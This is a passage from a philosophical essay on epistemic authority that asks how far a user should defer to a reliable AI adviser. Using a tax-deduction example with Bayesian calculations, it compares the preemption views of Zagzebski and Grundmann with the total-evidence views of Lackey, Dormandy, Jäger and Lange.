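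Keren says that in practical matters a person may take the best available option, but the best available way of forming a belief may still be too poor to justify it. Zagzebski recognizes the problem and says that her thesis needs some qualification, but Keren objects that she doesn't supply one. He thinks the missing condition is that the person must be justified in believing that the authority has good reasons of its own. An AI that is right 95% of the time is in a far better position than Sue, though a long run of correct answers is only indirect evidence that today's answer rests on good reasons.

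### Counting the same reason twice

If an authority's judgment is based on good reasons, the person may already have some of them. Raz's other argument for preemption is that anyone who adds these reasons to the authority's judgment will count them twice.

Suppose a surveyor values a house at £300,000 after taking off £20,000 for damp in the cellar. The damp does lower the value, but a buyer who sees it and takes off another £20,000 has counted it twice. In the tax case, the user's main reason for thinking the expense deductible might be a sentence in the official guidance. If the AI considered that sentence and still concluded that the expense was not deductible, its conclusion already takes the sentence into account, so the user shouldn't raise their credence in "deductible" because of it.

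The argument is sound within limits, but it doesn't justify full preemption. It applies only to reasons that the authority has considered. Katherine Dormandy has also argued that someone can weigh all their evidence without counting any of it twice. And a person's reading of a piece of evidence is distinct from the evidence itself. A hospital that listens to two radiologists about one X-ray doesn't count the X-ray twice, because each radiologist might notice something the other missed. A user who studies a sentence that the AI has also studied is a much weaker second reader, but defenders of preemption need a further argument to show that the user's opinion should count for nothing.

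### Preemption as a kind of defeat

In *Epistemic Authority: Preemption through Undercutting Defeat*, Constantin and Grundmann explain preemption in terms of undercutting defeat, which most philosophers already accept. They argue that learning what an authority believes gives a layperson a reason to adopt the belief, and also a reason to think that someone has evaluated the layperson's evidence better than the layperson can. The layperson should then stop relying directly on that evidence. They call this *source-sensitive defeat* because it counts against relying on one source, in this case the layperson's own assessment, but not on others.

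Grundmann illustrates this with Bryan, who is brilliant at mental arithmetic. Asked to add 175,998 and 22,453, Bryan answers 198,451 within seconds. Grundmann thinks your own mental calculation then has no role to play in settling the answer. He argues that it makes no difference if you get the same number, and that if you get a different one, you have very probably made a mistake, because Bryan is far better at arithmetic than you are.

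Grundmann believes that the total-evidence view cannot explain every case in which new information undermines a person's reasons. In *How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement*, he acknowledges that it can explain Kelp's example, in which an observer sees a surface that looks red and learns that it is under a red light. The observer can weigh the red appearance together with the fact about the light and find that they no longer support the belief that the surface is red. Grundmann's harder case is Judith, who performs a calculation perfectly and then learns that she has probably taken a drug that ruins people's arithmetic. Most people would say that she should lose confidence in her result. But her calculation proves the result, and adding facts to a proof cannot invalidate it. Grundmann reasons that if she should still give up the result, the news about the drug must have removed the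 calculation from consideration altogether.

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson dispute the principle that evidence of having reasoned badly makes it irrational to rely on reasoning that was in fact good. Grundmann admits that the principle is controversial and that he assumes it without a full defence. A supporter of total evidence could also resist the argument by saying that the evidence Judith has to weigh is that her result seemed right to her after she calculated it. This is normally strong evidence that a result is right, but it is very weak evidence when the person calculating has taken the drug. On this account, Judith can weigh all her evidence and will still lose confidence.

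### Two premises and three conditions

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann reduces the case for preemption to two premises. They concern a layperson who considers some domain-specific evidence, which the expert has already considered, in addition to the expert's judgment:

1. The layperson's resulting judgment will deviate from the expert's.
2. A judgment that deviates from the expert's in these conditions is most likely irrational.

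It follows that a layperson who uses such evidence will most likely reach an irrational judgment. The argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on its premises and on three conditions that Grundmann attaches to them. The layperson must have no reason to believe that they hold relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert relied on considerations from outside the domain, or that two different judgments could be equally rational responses to the same evidence. Grundmann thinks that all three conditions usually hold when a layperson consults an expert, and that the layperson usually knows this.

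The requirement of *no unshared evidence* fails most often with an AI adviser. For Grundmann, an authority need not know every detail of a layperson's situation, provided it has considered evidence of the same type, as scientists do when they deal with the usual objections to a theory. The AI has very probably considered the sentence in the guidance, but it cannot have considered an invoice that the user never mentioned. A user who remembers the invoice may still use it as evidence, whatever the AI has said.

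The requirement of *no outside considerations* would not be met if the AI based its "no" on a guess about how often the user drives the van on private trips, or if the developer had told it to advise against claiming anything doubtful. In either case, the answer would depend on more than the AI's better understanding of the tax rules.

Arithmetic always meets the requirement of *a single rational response*, which is partly why Bryan is such a persuasive example. Tax law does not always meet it, since two competent accountants might read the same rule about mixed business and private use and reasonably reach credences of 0.6 and 0.8 that a purchase qualifies. Philosophers disagree about whether two different credences can both be rational on the same evidence, and Grundmann assumes by default that they cannot. Even if they can, this helps the user only to a limited extent, because an untrained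 reader's credence might lie well outside the range that competent readers could defend.

### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is plausible for credences but doubtful for plain yes-or-no beliefs. A user who gives a little weight to their own reasons may still believe, with the AI, that the expense is not deductible. Lackey has suggested that a layperson could also give the expert enough weight to end up with exactly the expert's credence. Hexsel replies that this is hard to understand, since evidence with any weight should move a person's credence at least slightly. That seems right, though the deviation may be very small. The premise also assumes that the layperson knows the expert's credence, since they can hardly deviate from a number they don't have. If the AI answers only "no", the user can work out from its record that such answers are right 95% of the time, but the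 AI might have been nearly certain about this one or only slightly more confident in "no" than in "yes".

The argument depends more on the second premise, which is also more open to doubt. On Hexsel's reconstruction, Constantin and Grundmann argue that the layperson has reason to think that the authority is better at collecting and evaluating evidence, and therefore that the authority's credence is more accurate than their own. So it would be irrational to adopt any other credence. But "their own" credence can mean either the one they held before they consulted the authority or the one they reach by combining the authority's opinion with their own reasons. The authority's superiority shows that its credence is more accurate than the first, but preemption requires that it is also more accurate than the second.

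The table of 1,000 questions suggests it might not be. The AI is right 98% of the time when the user agrees with it and 89% of the time when the user disagrees. A user who has a credence of 0.95 in every answer ignores this difference. Grundmann's dilemma about Bryan has the same gap, since finding that your answer matches Bryan's should make you slightly more confident in it.

A defender of preemption can reply that those percentages assume the AI's errors and the user's are independent. If the AI had instead responded perfectly to all the evidence, and had already lowered its credence on exactly the questions where a person like the user would be likely to disagree, the user's opinion would add nothing. The second premise describes this situation, since it takes the expert's judgment to be the rational response to the evidence. But an AI that is right 95% of the time need not be in that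 situation on every question. Some of its errors may come from misleading evidence, and others may be mistakes in handling good evidence, which even a weaker reader could occasionally detect. It seems rational to allow for that possibility by adjusting one's credence a little. The second premise is much more convincing as a reason not to reject the AI's answer than as a reason not to make small adjustments.

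Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz give a more formal argument in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*. They argue that preemption is false given reasonable assumptions from reliabilism, the theory that justified beliefs are those that come from reliable processes. This is awkward for preemption because its original appeal was that it would make people's beliefs more reliable.

Grundmann concedes, persuaded by several philosophers, that undercutting defeat comes in degrees. If a person has only weak or second-hand evidence that somebody is an expert, the expert's opinion undercuts the person's own reasons only in part. Many AI users are in this position. Someone who has seen an AI give twelve correct answers about home offices has some evidence that it is better than they are on that topic, but hardly enough to cancel their own reasons entirely. Grundmann believes that in most real cases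 the evidence of expertise is strong enough for full defeat. Where it isn't, he and the total-evidence theorists would both give the user's reasons some weight.

Grundmann (2026), in *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, still explains preemption through evidence that one's own reasoning is defective, and defends it against what he considers the ten most common challenges. He also wants to leave room for laypeople to scrutinize experts. His earlier *Facing Epistemic Authorities* proposed amending the principle that people should never stop using their own reasons. Under the amended principle, people should use their own reasons until they learn an authority's judgment on the question, and then set aside only the domain-specific ones. A user could therefore still reject the AI's answer because every accountant disagreed with it, or because it contradicted itself.

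### AI preemptionism

Lange applies the preemption view to AI systems that their users recognize as authorities, and calls the result *AI preemptionism*. He rejects this position, but thinks it has strong appeal, more than the same position has when applied to human experts.

The case for deferring to an AI adviser is the track record argument, applied to an adviser with a better record than human experts. Some AI systems in narrow fields do not get tired, lack certain human biases and answer the same question more consistently than people do. They can also improve quickly, whereas a human expert takes many years to become good. A user with such an adviser has less to gain by keeping to their own judgment.

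The arithmetic supports him. The next table keeps the user's reliability at 70% and varies only the adviser's, again assuming that their errors are independent. A user might overrule the adviser whenever they feel certain. The last column shows how many times as common that feeling must be in disagreements where the user is right, compared with those where they are wrong, before this policy can help.

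| Adviser's reliability | Disagreements in which the user is right | Ratio the user's certainty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 44% | 1.3 |
| 85% | 29% | 2.4 |
| 95% | 11% | 8.1 |
| 99% | 2% | 42 |

Lackey's policy of making exceptions is easy to defend with the weakest of these advisers, because a user will probably benefit from it if their certainty is any guide to whether they are right. The user would need to be an extraordinarily good judge of their own reliability to benefit from it with the strongest. A larger gap in reliability between adviser and user also strengthens Constantin and Grundmann's argument, because it makes a disagreement more likely to come from the user's mistake.

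High reliability, however, does not help satisfy the condition about unshared evidence. An AI that is right 99% of the time is no more likely than a less reliable one to have information about an invoice that the user forgot to mention. Lange fears that users who have seen an AI succeed repeatedly will overlook this, because they may assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account.

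## The case for keeping one's own reasons in the balance

Supporters of the total-evidence view disagree about how much a user's own reasons can still matter once an authority has answered, especially when those reasons count against its answer.

### Experts as advisers

Lackey uses a trial to illustrate her view that experts are advisers. The prosecution and the defence may each call an expert, and nobody tells the jurors that an expert's word replaces the other evidence. If it did, she says, the jurors would have little to do.

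The example supports less than she wants, because most of what a juror weighs lies outside any one expert's subject. Suppose a forensic scientist testifies to finding gunshot residue on the defendant's sleeve. The jurors must still decide whether to believe the friend who says the defendant spent that morning at a shooting range. Grundmann's version of preemption also allows this, since it sets aside only domain-specific reasons. The two views differ over a juror who once read an article about residue and doubts the scientist's analysis. The adviser model gives that doubt some weight, but it is much less obvious that the juror should.

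Hardwig would say that listeners who know nothing about a subject can only trust the expert blindly. Lackey replies that they may still have plenty of evidence that the expert is reliable. Weighing that evidence can make them virtually certain to accept the expert's answer. She compares experts to personal trainers, who sometimes almost do the exercise for the client and sometimes stand back and watch, so her model allows very heavy dependence. On either view, a user who knows nothing about tax should have a credence of 0.95 in the AI's "no".

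She also argues that preemption would make the beliefs of cults and white supremacists rational. Someone raised in such a group may judge, as carefully as they can, that its leaders are the best guides to the truth. Jäger (2022), in the handbook chapter *Epistemic Authority*, answers that the leaders are not authorities if an authority must be better placed to find the truth. He admits that this doesn't help people who have picked the wrong authority. But weighing the leaders' views against their own reasons may not help them much either, if the group also supplied the rest of their evidence.

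Lackey also argues that experts owe it to their listeners to be able to answer questions about what they assert. In her example, Matilda, a cancer specialist, tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. Matilda knows this only because a competent colleague told her in passing, and she has not seen the test results. Lackey thinks Matilda should not simply assert the diagnosis, because she could not answer questions about it. This seems right as a standard for doctors, but it doesn't establish how much weight the patient should give his own theory about the pain in his abdomen.

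The adviser model is also supposed to make good experts easier to find. Even when listeners can't tell which of two experts is right, they can tell which one explains things clearly, listens to their concerns and keeps an open mind. Relying on these qualities is more dangerous than helpful with an AI adviser, because a language model can be just as clear and patient when it is wrong.

Stewart (2019), in *Expertise and Authority*, defends a version of epistemic authority against Lackey's criticisms and argues that the adviser model lacks the advantages she claims for it. Stewart's final view is a hybrid in which epistemic and moral concerns determine whether to treat an expert as an authority or as an adviser. A user might then treat the same AI as an authority on the tax rules and as an adviser on whether to give up work to look after a parent. Leonard (2025), in *Authoritative Testimony,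 Preemptive Reasons, and Opinionated Apprentices*, counts Stewart among the defenders of preemption, while Jäger counts Stewart among its moderate opponents, who accept it in some circumstances but not as a general rule.

### Reasons that support the authority's answer

Katherine Dormandy's proper-basing view treats reasons for the authority's answer differently from reasons against it. It relies on the distinction between having a reason for a belief and basing the belief on that reason. A hiker in the Alps might conclude, after reading a little about mountain flowers, that the purple ones in the meadow are Bavarian gentians. The botanist leading the tour then says the same. On Zagzebski's version of preemption, the hiker still has the reason that came from reading, but must now base the belief on the botanist's word alone. Dormandy finds it odd that gaining a better reason should oblige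 anyone to stop basing a belief on a good one.

She points out that Raz did not require this for action. He thought an authority's directive excludes only people's reasons for disobeying it. The law against killing is enough of a reason not to kill, but it is surely better to refrain also because killing is wrong. Constantin and Grundmann reject the parallel for belief because they think adding a supporting reason to an authority's judgment counts that reason twice.

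Dormandy's main argument is that a claim is often more probable given both the authority's belief in it and the user's own reason for it than given the authority's belief alone. She limits this to informed amateurs, people who have done some research on a subject that isn't beyond them. If the claim is true, there should be evidence of it outside the minds of authorities, and an informed amateur can expect to find some of that evidence.

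In the tax case, for example, the AI's "no" is 95% likely to be right, which is odds of 19 to 1. Suppose the user has also found a published decision that refused a similar expense, and that the user finds such a decision in 60% of the cases where the AI's "no" is correct and in 40% of those where it isn't. The odds become 19 × 60/40, or 28.5 to 1, and the user's credence in "no" rises from 0.95 to about 0.966.

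Dormandy gives two answers to the charge of double counting. The first is that a reason counted twice could not add to the probability, whereas *r* does, but that is the very claim her opponents dispute. The second is that *r* remains a separate piece of information even when the authority is known to have relied on it. If the botanist turns out to be a fraud, the hiker's reading is no worse than before. Jäger similarly argues that the user learns that the authority believes the claim partly because of *r*, which is a different fact from *r* itself.

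They are right that these are separate facts, but one may still add nothing to the other. Finding *r* raises the odds that the AI's answer is correct only if the user would find *r* more often when the answer is correct than when it is wrong. If the user would find it equally often in both cases, the odds stay at 19 to 1. Philosophers then say that the AI's judgment *screens off* the user's reason, and Dormandy accepts that this happens when the user learned the reason from the authority.

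A supporting reason can even make the answer less probable. Suppose the AI has also read the published decisions, and that when it wrongly answers "no", one of them has usually misled it. The user might then find a decision supporting "no" in 60% of the cases where the AI's "no" is correct and in 90% of those where it is wrong. Finding one would lower the odds that "no" is correct to about 12.7 to 1, and the user's credence to 0.927. Dormandy's argument therefore works for only some informed amateurs, and it works best when the user's reason and the AI's mistakes have different sources.

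She also argues that keeping supporting reasons makes a belief more stable. Before the Brexit referendum, a poll of 100 people and a poll of 100,000 might both have found 50% planning to vote "remain". If each poll then adds ten people who all plan to vote "leave", the first figure drops to about 45% and the second hardly changes. Similarly, a hiker who relies on both the botanist and the reading can lose either one and still have grounds for the belief.

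A defender of preemption can say that the hiker is free to return to the old reasons if the botanist proves to be a fraud. Dormandy replies that the hiker may have forgotten them by then. Lackey has a worse fear, that people who have relied on an authority for years will have passed up many chances to gather other evidence. These are real risks for someone who uses the same AI every day. But a user can keep a note of their reasons in case the AI proves unreliable, without letting those reasons raise their credence today. Stability is also a drawback if the AI later corrects its "no" to "yes", because a user who had other grounds for "no" will be slower to accept the correction.

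### Reasons against the authority's answer

Dormandy agrees with the preemption view that a user should not let contrary reasons count against an authority, but she explains this differently. She thinks the authority's judgment removes the force of every reason against it, just as learning about the red light in Kelp's example removes the force of the surface's red appearance as evidence that it is red. The user can assume that the authority has already considered and rejected those reasons, so no special rule is needed to exclude them.

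If a contrary reason keeps some force, she concludes that the adviser was never a full authority for that person. Other philosophers call such an adviser a "guru", somebody whose opinion should strongly influence yours without replacing it. A supervisor might be a guru to a doctoral student who knows too much to replace their own opinion with the supervisor's, but too little to be the supervisor's equal.

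This is hard to reconcile with what Dormandy says about supporting reasons. On the tax figures from the previous section, the AI is right 98% of the time when the user agrees with it and 89% of the time when they disagree. They agree about twice as often as they disagree, so the AI is right 95% of the time overall. A user who followed the proper-basing view would raise their confidence to 98% when the AI agreed with them and keep it at 95% when it didn't. Their confidence would then average about 97%, although the AI is right only 95% of the time.

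The same arithmetic applies to any adviser. If agreement should raise the user's credence, disagreement should lower it, since otherwise the user will be overconfident on average. Dormandy could reply that an AI that is right 95% of the time is only a guru. That would be consistent, but if an adviser were so good that contrary reasons carried no weight, supporting reasons would carry none either.

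### When the user and the authority already agree

Discussion of the preemption view has mostly concerned disagreement, where the view seems most sensible. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (Jäger 2015) applies it to cases in which a person and an authority already hold the same belief. The person then has nothing to correct, but under the preemption view they must still replace all their reasons with the fact that the authority agrees. In his later chapter, Jäger argues that a person who doesn't know the authority's reasons could sensibly take the agreement as a sign that their own reasons were good. He also doubts whether people can keep in mind a reason they think is good without using it. Jurors have the same difficulty when a judge tells them to disregard a remark they have just heard.

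Jäger extends the objection to cases in which the adviser and the person advised lean the same way with different degrees of confidence. Suppose the user has a credence of 0.8 that an expense is deductible, and the AI puts the probability at 0.7. On the preemption view, the user should drop to 0.7 after learning that a better judge leans the same way. This is correct if the AI has seen everything the user has and has judged it well, although it looks strange. If the two had relied on entirely separate evidence, and each had started from a credence of 0.5, their combined evidence would support a credence of about 0.9. Jäger's cases show that preemption can be wrong about agreement, but a user who always raised their credence when the AI agreed would often be wrong too.

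Grundmann's argument against deviating from an expert also applies when the layperson agrees with the expert, because raising one's confidence from 0.95 to 0.97 is as much a deviation as lowering it to 0.93. A layperson who adds their own reasons to the expert's judgment might count evidence the expert has already used, rely on something the expert knows to be irrelevant, or weigh the evidence wrongly. On this argument, it is safer to rely on the expert alone. This is persuasive if the user knows how confident the AI is about the current question, but less so if they know only its record.

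In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, Lackey (2016) responds to Sarah Wright, who had defended a restricted form of preemption. Lackey argues that people should neither always add their own reasons to an authority's nor always replace their own with the authority's, even if we consider only cases of agreement.

Leonard tests the preemption view by adding a student's opinion to an expert's. Fiona has a sore foot, caused by either Condition A or Condition B. In one version, she sees only Phyllis, an expert physician, who diagnoses Condition A. In another, Phyllis and Irene, a talented student, examine the same evidence independently, and both diagnose Condition A. Leonard thinks Fiona should be at least slightly more confident in the second version. If Phyllis's opinion preempts everything else, Irene's should add nothing, and Fiona should be equally confident in both versions.

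Leonard considers the reply that Irene is also an authority for Fiona, since she knows far more about medicine. The problem returns if Fiona is herself a student as good as Irene, because neither can then be an authority for the other. In a third version, Irene diagnoses Condition B and Phyllis still says A. Leonard thinks Fiona should now be a little less confident than if she had seen Phyllis alone. Leonard aims this version at a view suggested by Dormandy's work, on which an authority preempts only contrary reasons. It counts equally against Dormandy's own view, which gives Irene's dissent no force.

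The cases are convincing against Zagzebski's version of preemption but not clearly against Grundmann's. Grundmann lets laypeople use what other experts think, because other people's opinions are not domain-specific reasons. If that extends to promising students, he can agree with Leonard about Fiona. Leonard also specifies that Phyllis hears Irene's diagnosis before giving her own. If Phyllis had then told Fiona exactly how confident she was, her figure might already reflect Irene's opinion, and Fiona would be counting that opinion twice. A user who asks a second, slightly weaker AI is in a similar position to Fiona, provided that the two AIs don't make the same mistakes.

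### Versions for AI advisers

Lange adapts the total-evidence view to AI systems that qualify as authorities. He proposes that a user should withhold or revisit deference in four circumstances:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the AI.
- **Undermined reliability:** there is evidence that the AI is systematically biased or keeps making errors.
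- **Conflicting authority:** a human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, the user should defer. A forgotten invoice would meet the last condition. Lange says the user can then either give the AI the new information and ask again, or weigh their own reasoning against its answer. Asking again will usually be better, because an AI that applies the tax rules better than the user will probably also do so with the invoice included.

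Lange's rule doesn't fit well with his definition of the view behind it. By that definition, the AI's answer adds to the user's reasons and never replaces them. But under the rule, a user who has studied the same guidance as the AI and disagrees about what it implies defers unless one of the other conditions applies. The user's reading of the guidance then seems to have no more influence than it would on the preemption view. Lange might mean only that the user should accept the AI's answer, perhaps with a little less confidence than usual, but the rule doesn't specify how much less.

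Lange mentions Wolkenstein as one of the few others to have approached deference to AI through the philosophy of authority. Wolkenstein writes about medical "black-box" systems, which turn a patient's data into a diagnosis in a way nobody can follow. He suggests that some people distrust these systems because they fear preemption. An ordinary test gives a doctor something to interpret, but these systems supply the diagnosis, and patients may feel they have to accept it in place of everything else they believe. Wolkenstein presents this as a hypothesis and knows of no study that has tested it.

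If he is right about the cause, the distrust rests on a mistake, because he thinks preemption is the wrong response to an authority. Yet his arguments against preemption also support a moderate amount of distrust. Trust comes in degrees, so a patient can give a system's diagnosis special weight and still want some protection against error. What the patient should do depends on what they already have:

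- With no earlier opinion to go on, they can accept the diagnosis of a system with proven reliability.
- If it agrees with an earlier opinion, they can add it to their reasons.
- If the two conflict, they should compare the sources, using the kinds of evidence Goldman listed for choosing between experts.

Wolkenstein allows that a second algorithm, even an opaque one, could provide this protection instead of a human, so long as something keeps track of whether the first is working. He also thinks people should demand more of a system before trusting it when a life is at stake. That is good advice about when to seek another test, but high stakes are a poor reason for giving a patient's own opinion more weight, because they do not make it any more likely to be right.

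### Whether AI makes the objections stronger

Lange argues that three standard objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI. The objections are that the authority may not have considered all of a person's reasons, that a community may trap its members in bad beliefs, and that a person may lose their own grounds for belief. His case relies on the claim that AI systems do not show hesitation, self-doubt or their reasoning, so users lack the signs that would warn them about a human expert.

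This describes an image classifier that labels an X-ray without comment, but not current language models, whose answers routinely include reasons and often include expressions of uncertainty. A user can look for gaps and contradictions in these answers, much as they would with a human adviser. Lange himself cites a 2023 finding that language models' answers to multiple-choice questions could depend on the order of the options. A user can look for this sign of failure by asking again with the options rearranged.

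These signs are useful if the AI is wrong more often when they appear. Suppose the tax AI says it is unsure on 100 questions out of 1,000 and gets 30 of them wrong, while it gets only 20 of the other 900 wrong. It is still right 95% of the time overall, but only 70% of the time when it says it is unsure, which is the same as the user's average. Its doubts would then be a good guide to when the user's own reasons matter. If it were wrong 5% of the time whether or not it said it was unsure, its doubts would be no use as a guide. The user can find out which is the case by counting the AI's mistakes both when it says it is unsure and when it doesn't.

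The reasons an AI adviser states have a similar limitation, because an explanation that reads well may not describe what produced the answer. Stated reasons still weaken Lange's third objection, since they give the user something in place of the grounds the user has set aside.

His point about bad communities is more convincing. People in a misguided group can sometimes meet outsiders who think differently, but an AI that also selects a person's news and search results could shape the evidence they would use to judge it, without their noticing. Keeping one's own reasons only partly solves this problem, because some of those reasons may have come from the same AI.

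### Where the verdicts differ

The table shows how confident a user should be in the AI's answer to the tax question under each view, if they know only that the AI is right 95% of the time and they are right 70% of the time. It assumes that the user and the AI make mistakes independently, and that "defer" in Lange's rule means adopting the adviser's credence.

| What the user has | Preemption view | Adviser model | Proper-basing view | Four-condition rule |
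|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons of their own | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A reading of the guidance that supports the AI | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| A reading of the guidance that opposes the AI | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A relevant invoice the AI has not seen | Use it | Use it | Use it | Use it |

The two camps agree about the last row, though people often expect them not to. Grundmann's preemption no longer applies when there is evidence that the authority has not considered, and Lange's rule suspends deference for the same reason. Dormandy says that someone with inside information, such as having spray-painted the flowers purple, should not treat the botanist as an authority on those flowers. The two camps also agree that a user shouldn't defer outside the AI's domain, and that disagreement from an equally good authority matters. They differ only in how they explain these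 cases, since one camp says that preemption no longer applies and the other says that the user's evidence now carries more weight.

Jäger illustrates how hard it can be to know which case one is in. The philosopher Bocheński, as a trainee pilot, carefully planned a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called it nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, and took off without explaining why. Bocheński followed him. Both camps could approve if the instructor had already considered the trainee's calculations, and both would let the trainee keep using them if he hadn't. The story doesn't establish whether he had, and Bocheński may not have known either.

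The two camps recommend different credences in the middle rows of the table, where the user and the AI have interpreted the same material. Even there, on every view the user should accept the AI's "no". When the adviser is hesitant, as in Grundmann's example of an authority with a credence of 0.55, the answer the user should accept can also change on the adviser model, though not on the preemption view.

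A difference in credence can matter even when the answer stays the same. Suppose users pay an accountant to check any expense they are less than 90% sure about. After disagreeing with the AI about an expense, a user who follows the preemption view is 95% sure of the AI's answer and doesn't claim the expense, while a user who follows the adviser model is 89% sure and pays the accountant.

Hauswald argues in *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* that some attempts to rescue preemption by qualifying it cannot explain how a layperson could rationally go on disagreeing with an authority. Grundmann's exceptions allow for this when the layperson has evidence of their own, but not when they only have a different reading of evidence the authority has already considered. Total-evidence theorists can allow for disagreement in that case too, but they then have to say how much the layperson's reading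 should count.

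## How much weight one's own opinion should get

A user can calculate how much weight their own opinion should get if they know how often they and the AI each make mistakes, and how often both make the same mistake. The calculation also shows when the preemption view is right about that weight.

### Deference and screening off in symbols

Let H be the claim that the expense is not deductible, and let P(H) be the user's credence in it. P(H | F) is the user's credence in H given some further fact F. *Complete deference* means adopting the adviser's credence as your own:

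P(H | the AI's credence in H is x) = x

If the AI's credence is 0.95, the user's becomes 0.95, whether it was 0.1 or 0.8 before.

*Screening off* concerns the user's evidence. Let J be the AI's judgment and E the user's evidence, which would change the probability of H if the user had nothing else to go on. J screens off E when

P(H | J and E) = P(H | J)

Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, illustrates this with a detective who looks for a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene. The fingerprints matter because they are evidence that the suspect was there. Once the detective knows that the suspect was there at the time of the crime, the fingerprints add nothing to the case. His real-world example is a voter from either Alabama or Massachusetts. The voter's state is good evidence of whether they voted for Barack Obama in 2008. But polls showed that voters who supported abortion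 rights backed Obama at about the same rate in both states, so the state no longer matters to someone who knows that the voter supports abortion rights.

A reliable AI's judgment screens off the user's opinion only if the AI is right equally often whether or not the user agrees with it. Reliability alone doesn't guarantee that the AI screens off the user's evidence.

### Experts and gurus

Complete deference is a mistake when the user has *private evidence*, meaning relevant information that the AI has not taken into account. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines a man who has been secretly seeding the clouds. A weather forecaster who doesn't know this puts the chance of rain at 5%. His credence should be the one she would have if she knew about the seeding, so he should neither adopt her 5% nor ignore her.

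Elga calls an adviser an *expert* for you if you should adopt her credence as it stands, and a *guru* if you should adopt the credence she would have with your extra information. (In the previous section, "guru" meant an adviser whose opinion should influence yours without replacing it.) If P′ stands for the adviser's credences and X for your extra information, the two rules are:

- **Expert:** P(H | the adviser's credences are P′) = P′(H)
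- **Guru:** P(H | the adviser's credences are P′) = P′(H | X)

The AI is a guru in this case because the user has evidence it lacks, the forgotten invoice. Suppose the AI's credence in "not deductible" is 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, and it would consider the invoice ten times as likely to exist if the expense were deductible as if it were not. Taking the invoice into account lowers the odds to 1.9 to 1, so the user's credence should be about 0.66. The guru's judgment completely replaces the user's own reading of the tax guidance, and the user adds only the private evidence.

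The philosopher Bokros, whose model of deference Lange cites in support of the total-evidence view, notes that people can rarely predict how a guru would respond to new information. In her example, a chief inspector is confident that suspect A committed a murder, for reasons she can't disclose. An amateur detective finds a clue that seems to point to suspect B, but combined with the inspector's confidential files, it might point back to A. The amateur should give the inspector the clue and wait. Likewise, the tax user can show the AI the invoice.

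### The tax question

Now suppose the user has no private evidence and has simply read the same guidance differently. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence, is easiest to use with odds. You multiply the odds on a claim by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as likely the evidence would be if the claim were true as if it were false.

Before anyone has looked at the question, let the odds on H be even, 1 to 1. An AI that is right 95% of the time answers "not deductible" in 95% of the cases where that is true and 5% of the cases where it is false, so its answer has a likelihood ratio of 19. The user, who is right 70% of the time, has concluded that the expense is deductible. That conclusion is 70/30, or 7/3, times as likely if H is false. If their errors are conditionally independent, the user can combine the two ratios by dividing:

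odds on H = 19 ÷ 7/3 = 57/7, or about 8.1 to 1

This is a probability of 57/64, or about 89%, the same figure obtained in earlier sections by counting questions. The user's opinion has lowered their confidence from 95% to 89% without changing the verdict. The verdict would change only if the user's likelihood ratio were above 19, which would require them to be right more than 95% of the time.

With an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 999. After a disagreement, the odds on its answer are about 428 to 1, a probability of 99.8%. A user who ignored their own opinion and adopted a credence of 99.9% would be about an eighth of a percentage point too confident, which is too little to matter for most purposes.

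However good the AI is, the user's disagreement multiplies the odds that it is wrong by 7/3. The chance of an error rises from 5% to 11% for the first AI, and from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 430 for the second. Someone deciding whether to launch a rocket might accept a 1 in 1,000 risk but not a 1 in 430 risk, and would then have reason to take a weak reader's disagreement seriously.

The assumption of even prior odds also matters. Suppose four-fifths of the expenses people ask about are deductible, and the AI is right 95% of the time about deductible and non-deductible expenses alike. Out of 1,000 expenses, it correctly answers "not deductible" for 190 and wrongly for 40, so this answer is right only 83% of the time, and 67% of the time when the user disagrees. If a user has measured how often the AI's "not deductible" answers are right, that rate already reflects the share of expenses that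 are deductible, and the user should not adjust for it again.

Averaging the two credences, as many people would be tempted to do, gives too low a figure. The AI's credence in "not deductible" is 0.95 and the user's is 0.3, so the average is about 0.63, far below the 0.89 that Bayes's rule gives. Averaging is even less reasonable when the two agree. If the user's credence in "not deductible" were 0.7, the average would be about 0.83, which is lower than the AI's 0.95 even though the user had independently reached the same answer.

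Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, recommend multiplying instead. If one person's credence in a claim is p and the other's is q, both should move to

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

With credences of 0.95 and 0.3 the formula gives 0.89, and with 0.95 and 0.7 it gives 0.98, the same as the calculations with odds. The second result is higher than either person's starting credence, an effect that Easwaran and colleagues call *synergy*. They argue that synergy is often rational and that averaging can never produce it. Averaging also makes the result depend on the order in which a person hears from several advisers. Easwaran and colleagues offer their formula only as a shortcut, since they think Bayes's rule is correct for anyone who can apply it. Applying it in full would require opinions about how likely each adviser is to report each possible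 credence, which nobody has.

### When both make the same mistakes

Multiplying two people's credences is appropriate when their opinions rest on separate evidence. Dietrich showed that, for opinions about objective chances, multiplying has the same effect as adding the other person's evidence to your own. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains and extends this result. If the user and the AI both relied on the same sentence in the guidance, multiplying their credences counts that sentence twice.

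Bokros argues against adding one's own evidence to the opinion of an authority that has already considered it. Suppose the authority has a credence of 0.86 in a claim, and a layperson adds their supporting evidence to that opinion and ends up above 0.86. If this were rational, the layperson's credence would now be more accurate than the authority's, and the authority ought to defer to the layperson, which is absurd. The argument assumes that the authority handled the evidence as well as anyone could. If the authority sometimes makes mistakes, a second reader's agreement could reasonably make even the authority a little more confident.

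How much more confident the user should be depends on whether the user and the AI make the same errors. The next table again covers 1,000 questions on which the AI makes 50 errors and the user makes 300. It varies how many of the AI's errors the user avoids.

| AI errors (out of 50) on which the user is right | AI is right when they disagree | AI is right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 35 (independent errors) | 89.1% | 97.8% |
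| 25 | 91.7% | 96.4% |
| 14 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
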